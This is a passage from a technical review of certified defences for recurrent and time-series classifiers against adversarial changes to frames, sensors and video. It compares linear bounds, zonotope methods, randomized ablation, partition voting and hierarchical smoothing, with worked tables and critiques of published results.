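This step is derived from the published bound, but Lin and Hong do not take it themselves. The weighted sum $F_j^U$ is at least as high as the true score for every input in the $L_\infty$ box, which contains the three-limit set. The two-step calculation for a linear score gives the exact maximum of this weighted sum over the three-limit set. The new bound is therefore never below the true score and never above the original bound.

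Bounding the difference between two scores is better than bounding each score separately. Suppose the attacker may alter one frame, and the correct label leads by 0.15. Altering frame 1 can lower the correct score by 0.1, and altering frame 2 can raise the wrong score by 0.1. Separate bounds count both changes, for a total swing of 0.2, so the proof fails. But the attacker can make only one of them, so the lead stays at 0.05 or more. Bounding the difference gives a single set of weights and avoids counting both changes.

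The earlier four-frame example can illustrate the calculation. Suppose its weights now come from a linear lower bound on the correct label's lead over one other label, and that this bound equals 0.25 on the clean input. The true lead would be somewhat larger, because the enclosing lines cost something even there. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the guaranteed lead is:

| | $m = 1$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
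| $k = 1$ | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| $k = 2$ | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| $k = 3$ | 0.08 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| $k = 4$ | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

A positive number proves that no permitted change can make that label win. The original bound corresponds to the bottom-right cell and fails, but the same weights prove that an attacker who can alter two values in each of two frames can't make this label win. A negative number meant that an attack existed for a linear classifier, but for a network it means only that this proof failed.

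The table keeps the lines from the larger $L_\infty$ box. Recalculating the ranges in step 1 under the three limits would narrow them. For example, if a hidden unit gives equal weight to 17 sensors and $m = 2$, the range for its input at the first frame is 2/17 as wide as when every sensor may change. At later frames, the same rule selects the $k$ most influential frames so far. Narrower ranges cross zero less often, so more units need no approximation.

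Ko and colleagues point out that their method also works when only some of the frames change, so it handles an attacker limited to known frames. If the attacker can choose any three of 30 frames, one could run a separate proof for each of the 4,060 combinations. Each proof would use ranges calculated for its own frames, so the result could be tighter than a single bound, but it would take thousands of times as much computation.

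### Splitting uncertain units

When the first proof fails, Lin and Hong look for a hidden unit whose input range crosses zero and split the problem into two branches, one where the unit's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. A ReLU unit is linear in each branch, so its approximation error disappears. The program recalculates the later ranges in each branch and certifies the input only if both proofs succeed. In their invented example, the first proof fails with 0.18 against 0.21. Splitting one unit gives 0.23 against 0.19 in one branch and 0.27 against 0.17 in the other, so both proofs succeed.

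Splitting every uncertain unit is impractical, because 20 units give about a million branches. Lin and Hong rank the units with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each one contributes to the score, and keep the top five. They split the earliest of these first, because an improvement at an early frame carries forward to later frames.

They tested 50 inputs per dataset, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the ordinary proof failed, and then tried splitting at that size. These are the results for networks with 32 hidden units:

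| Data | Frames | Proofs rescued, ReLU | Proofs rescued, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 8 | 33 of 47 | 28 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 12 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 24 | 19 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 32 | 17 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 24 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 11 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

Splitting helped less on longer sequences, where a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. For tanh networks with 128 hidden units, it rescued none of the 50 proofs on pen strokes of 35 or 40 frames. (The tanh function is a smooth curve between −1 and 1, so splitting a unit reduces its error but doesn't remove it.)

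A proof rescued by splitting may also be a small improvement, because the ordinary proof had usually succeeded for changes only 0.001 smaller. The table shows how often splitting helped, but not how much larger the certified changes became. Lin and Hong also certified inputs without checking whether the network had classified them correctly, so some certificates may prove that a wrong label would stay the same.

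For small LSTMs that read handwritten digits, each split point was chosen to minimize the area between the enclosing lines. With 8 hidden units, splitting completed 38 of 49 proofs that had previously failed at 2 frames, and 15 of 50 at 7 frames. Splitting does not depend on how the last step treats the perturbation, so it could be combined with the bound for the three limits.

### Changes to one frame or to all of them

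A certificate against multi-frame attacks also covers one-frame attacks, but the reverse does not hold. Zhang and colleagues support the latter claim only by arguing that a one-frame certificate leaves some multi-frame sequences unchecked, so adversarial examples may exist among them. The earlier alarm example shows that such failures do occur.

The RNN-Guard method follows a set of possible values through the network as a zonotope, which writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Suppose $x = 1 + e$ and $y = 1 - e$, where $e$ is one such unknown. Using a separate range for each value would put both between 0 and 2, and their sum between 0 and 4. The zonotope retains the shared $e$, so the $e$ terms cancel and the sum is exactly 2.

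The enclosure loses accuracy when the values pass through a curve such as tanh. If the input is between 0 and 2, the true output is between 0 and 0.96. A zonotope encloses the curve between two parallel sloping lines, and the upper line reaches about 1.25 at the right end, although tanh never exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore intersect the zonotope with a simple box from 0 to 0.96. They call the result an InterZono. The sloping lines preserve the relationships between values, and the box removes outputs that the curve can't produce. (The printed formula for the box uses the range before tanh instead of after it, which must be a slip.)

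On film reviews, the box raised the share of inputs that Zhang and colleagues could certify for a 32-unit LSTM from 6.80% to 14.81% in the same running time. This 2.18-fold increase was the largest relative gain in eight tests. For a GRU of the same size, the share rose only from 17.38% to 17.83%.

They also trained networks to keep the worst case within the enclosure low. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.03 or 0.05, depending on the dataset, these networks had higher certified accuracy than the best alternative training method. The smallest gain was 15.47 percentage points, over networks trained on PGD examples (65.29% against 49.82%), and the largest was 67.65 points, where the best alternative scored zero. All the data were text, and the changes applied to the lists of numbers that represent words, so these results are weak evidence about sensor readings.

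The gains in certified accuracy are also larger than the gains in robustness, because the training optimizes the same enclosure that the evaluation uses. A network trained differently may be robust even if this enclosure is too crude to prove it. On film reviews, the 32-unit LSTM had a certified accuracy of 65.29% after RNN-Guard training and 1.00% after training on one-step adversarial examples. Under an adaptive attack, which searches for the most effective method against each defence, their accuracies were 56.80% and 54.26%.

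Those figures reveal a more serious problem. No permitted attack should be able to push accuracy below the certified level on the same inputs. The reported attacks did so in every comparison, including these:

| Network trained with RNN-Guard | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, simple recurrent network | 65.29% | 61.37% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 65.29% | 56.80% |
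| Film reviews, GRU | 64.58% | 57.94% |
| Toxic comments, simple recurrent network | 76.41% | 36.56% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the other settings as the same in both experiments. Either the attacks exceeded the size limit, the two tests used different inputs or limits, or the certification program has an error. Until someone finds out which, the certified percentages are not reliable guarantees.

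### Were earlier certificates limited to one frame?

POPQORN's bound has a term for every frame, and its main experiment on handwritten digits lets all frames change together. Zhang and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that it focused on one-frame attacks. They say this of both earlier methods, POPQORN and Cert-RNN, and call their own method the first certified defence for recurrent networks against multi-frame attacks.

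The confusion may come from the other two experiments by Ko and colleagues, on pen strokes and on questions in English, which certify one frame at a time. Each frame of a question is a word, and a small certified size means that the classifier depends heavily on that word. For a question about a location, "mountain" was among the three most sensitive words. Lin and Hong use the same bounds with changes to every frame.

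Cert-RNN, a 2021 method by Du and colleagues, also uses zonotopes. Zhang and colleagues say that it is more precise and efficient than POPQORN, and that it certifies one frame at a time.

The claim of being first is more plausible for training than for certification. Ko and colleagues only measured the robustness of already trained networks. Zhang and colleagues turned that method into a training procedure, and the resulting networks had certified accuracies of 0 to 5.52% against multi-frame changes. These low accuracies are results for the adapted training procedure, so they do not show that the original bounds cannot cover several frames.

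### One sensor or all, at one step or all

Pal and colleagues used star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow linear constraints on the shared unknowns. Their battery and turbine networks are convolutional, so errors do not pass through a recurrent state.

The battery network reads five features, including voltage, current and temperature, at 30 time steps. A proof succeeds if every possible estimate stays within 5 percentage points of the true charge. The table gives the share of 100 successive inputs that passed, with the average run time in brackets. The noise is a percentage of the mean, although Pal and colleagues define it elsewhere as a percentage of the actual reading.

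| Noise | One feature, last step | One feature, all steps | All features, last step | All features, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% (0.71 s) | 100% (20.9 s) | 100% (0.77 s) | 100% (36.2 s) |
| 2.5% | 100% (0.71 s) | 100% (21.0 s) | 0% (0.83 s) | 0% (59.1 s) |
| 5% | 100% (0.71 s) | 100% (21.1 s) | 0% (0.90 s) | 0% (91.6 s) |

Altering all the features mattered far more than altering all the steps. At 2.5% noise, the proof failed for every input, whether the noise affected one step or all 30. The failures do not show that an attack exists, and on average 73.87% of the calculated range of estimates still fell within the permitted band.

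This average was the same to two decimal places whether noise was added to one step or to all of them. The single step was always the last one, so the network's latest estimate probably depends almost entirely on the latest readings. Noise at only the tenth step might have had no effect. The results support a tight limit on the number of altered features for this network, but they don't show that altering one frame is generally as harmful as altering 30.

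The table covers one chosen feature, while a value limit of 1 would let the attacker choose any of the five features. Covering a change to any single value at any step would take 150 proofs, one for each feature at each step, or less than two minutes per input at 0.71 seconds per proof. Pal and colleagues write that one-feature proofs took almost three times as long when all steps could change, but their run times give a factor of about thirty.

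The turbofan network reads 17 features, and its results are harder to interpret. The paper's text gives noise levels of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, but its table lists 1%, 2.5% and 5%. With noise in one feature at the last step, 13% of inputs passed at each noise level. With noise at all steps, the share fell from 13% to 8% as the noise increased. The permitted band extends 10 units on either side of the engine's true remaining life. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the network follows the true values poorly, so many inputs may have failed because the network's estimate was outside the band even without noise. Pal and colleagues did not include noise in all features at all steps because the proofs took too much computation.

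### Removing frames at random

A classifier can gain a certificate against changes of any size by reading only a few randomly chosen frames at a time. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed this method for the pixels of an image in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. For a time series, whole frames can serve as the units:

1. Choose a few frames at random and replace the others with a marker for missing data.
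2. Classify what is left.
3. Repeat many times and output the most common label.

Suppose the classifier keeps 5 of 30 frames and the attacker alters two. The probability that a sample contains at least one altered frame is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{28}{5}}{\binom{30}{5}} = 1 - \frac{25 \times 24}{30 \times 29} \approx 0.31$$

In the remaining samples, the classifier receives the same input as it would from the clean recording, so its answer can't change. The attack can therefore lower the top label's share of the votes by at most 0.31. If that share is above 0.81 on the clean recording, it stays above one half and the label stays the same. The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, or on how many values change in those two frames or by how much.

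The required share depends on how many frames the classifier keeps:

| Frames kept (of 30) | One altered frame | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 | Impossible |
| 10 | 0.83 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Keeping fewer frames strengthens the guarantee but gives the classifier less information. Some events are too brief for this method. If a fault appears in two of the 30 frames, only 31% of the samples contain any evidence of it, so the vote will miss it. No method could certify that fault against an attacker who can rewrite any two frames.

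The classifier usually estimates the share from a limited number of samples. With 1,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, requires an observed share of about 0.87 for 99.9% confidence that the true share is above 0.81. Choosing 5 of 30 frames gives only 142,506 possible samples, so a fast classifier could process them all and avoid this uncertainty.

The unit that the method removes should match what the attacker can alter. If an attacker may alter two values in each of three frames, a sample of 5 whole frames includes at least one altered frame 43% of the time. A sample of the same share of single values, 85 of 510, would include at least one of the six altered values 67% of the time, which is too often for any certificate. If the attacker controls the same two of 17 sensors throughout, the method can remove whole sensors instead. A sample of 3 sensors then includes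 at least one that the attacker controls 33% of the time, however many frames change.

### Votes from separate parts of the recording

Another option is to split the input into parts that do not overlap and train a separate classifier on each. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) describe a defence of this type in *Feature Partition Aggregation*. An altered frame belongs to only one part, so it can change only one vote. Changing a vote from the leading label to the runner-up reduces the lead by 2, so the result is safe against $k$ altered frames if

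$$n_1 - n_2 > 2k$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the top two labels. If ten classifiers read three frames each and vote 8 to 2, the lead is 6 and the result is safe against two altered frames. Three could produce a tie. This certificate needs no random samples, but each classifier has to work with a tenth of the recording.

How the frames are divided matters when an attacker can interfere only for one short period. If each part consists of three consecutive frames, a three-frame burst affects at most two parts and can reduce the lead by only 4, so a vote of 8 to 2 is safe. If the first part instead holds frames 1, 11 and 21, the second holds frames 2, 12 and 22, and so on, the same burst affects three parts. But this division gives each classifier frames from across the whole recording, which may make it more accurate.

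The parts can also be groups of sensors. If 17 classifiers read one sensor each, an attacker who controls the same two sensors throughout can change two votes, so a lead of more than 4 votes guarantees that the output stays the same. An attacker who can choose two new sensors in each of three frames can change six votes, so the lead would have to be more than 12.

### Adding noise to randomly chosen frames

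Removal and separate votes don't use the size limit, so their guarantee is the same whether the attacker can change a reading by 0.1 or by 1,000. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) limits both the number of altered units and the size of the changes. Its units can be the frames of a time series.

The method selects each frame with probability $p$, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the selected frames and leaves the others clean. A marker indicates to the classifier which frames have noise. As with random removal, the final label is the one the classifier outputs most often over many samples.

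The certificate allows for two cases. If noise misses any of the $k$ altered frames, the classifier may recognize the altered frame, so the proof assumes that it gives the wrong answer. If noise covers all $k$, which happens with probability $p^k$, the noise partly hides the change, and the usual bound for Gaussian noise applies. Let $q$ be the top label's share of the votes on the clean recording. Under attack, its share is at least

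$$p^k\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{q - (1 - p^k)}{p^k}\right) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. The label is safe if this number is above one half.

This formula can use all three limits. The frame limit sets $p^k$, and the three together limit the perturbation's $L_2$ length to $\epsilon\sqrt{km}$. If $k = 2$, $m = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the length is at most 0.2. With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the clean share must then be above about 0.80. If the attacker may alter all 17 values in both frames, the required share rises to 0.94.

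Ordinary randomized smoothing, which adds the same noise to every frame, would require shares of only about 0.66 and 0.88. Selecting frames is therefore worthwhile only if having about three clean frames out of 30 makes the classifier's votes much more consistent. This is most likely when the noise is strong enough to obscure the signal. Selecting frames also puts a fixed limit on the number of altered frames that can be certified, which is six when $p = 0.9$ because $0.9^7$ is below one half.

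Each of these certificates applies to a single recording, unlike Kumar and colleagues' certificate for sliding windows, which covers only average performance over a stream.

### Guarantees for video

In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2020) limit changes to a video's optical flow, which records how parts of the picture move from one frame to the next. They look for the smallest change in flow that would alter the label. Because they assume a known limit on how quickly the network's output can change, they can test a finite grid of flows and draw a valid conclusion about the flows in between.

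One approach treats the search as a game between two cooperating players. One player chooses which flow in the sequence to alter, and the other chooses which of its entries to change. These choices resemble the frame limit and the value limit. As the game continues, a gradient search lowers the upper bound on the smallest harmful change, and a separate search raises the lower bound. Both bounds are valid throughout, so the search can stop at any time.

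A limit on optical flow differs from a limit on frames. Altering one image in the middle of a video affects two flows, one from the previous image and one to the next. A change of lighting can also alter many pixels without any real motion, so the same perturbation can be large under one limit and small under the other.

Pal and colleagues suggested that their star sets could be extended to video, and Varghese and colleagues have since worked on verifying networks that process space and time together.

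Randomly removing frames can guarantee that altering one frame of a video won't change a classifier's output. If the classifier keeps 5 of 40 frames, a single altered frame appears in 12.5% of samples, so the top label must win a share of the samples above 0.625. The guarantee would cover warping as well as noise, whichever frame the attacker chose. For four altered frames, the required share rises to 0.93. Whether a video classifier can reach such shares from five frames depends on the task. Five frames may be enough to recognize a swimming pool but not to tell whether someone is opening or closing a door.

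If an attacker covers part of the image with a sticker of 10 by 10 pixels, the linear bound can use the sticker's shape instead of a value limit. $A_t$ would then be the largest sum of absolute weights inside any 10 by 10 square, of which an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 8,281. If the sticker has to stay in the same place across frames, the proof would add up the $k$ largest frame totals for each position and use the largest result.
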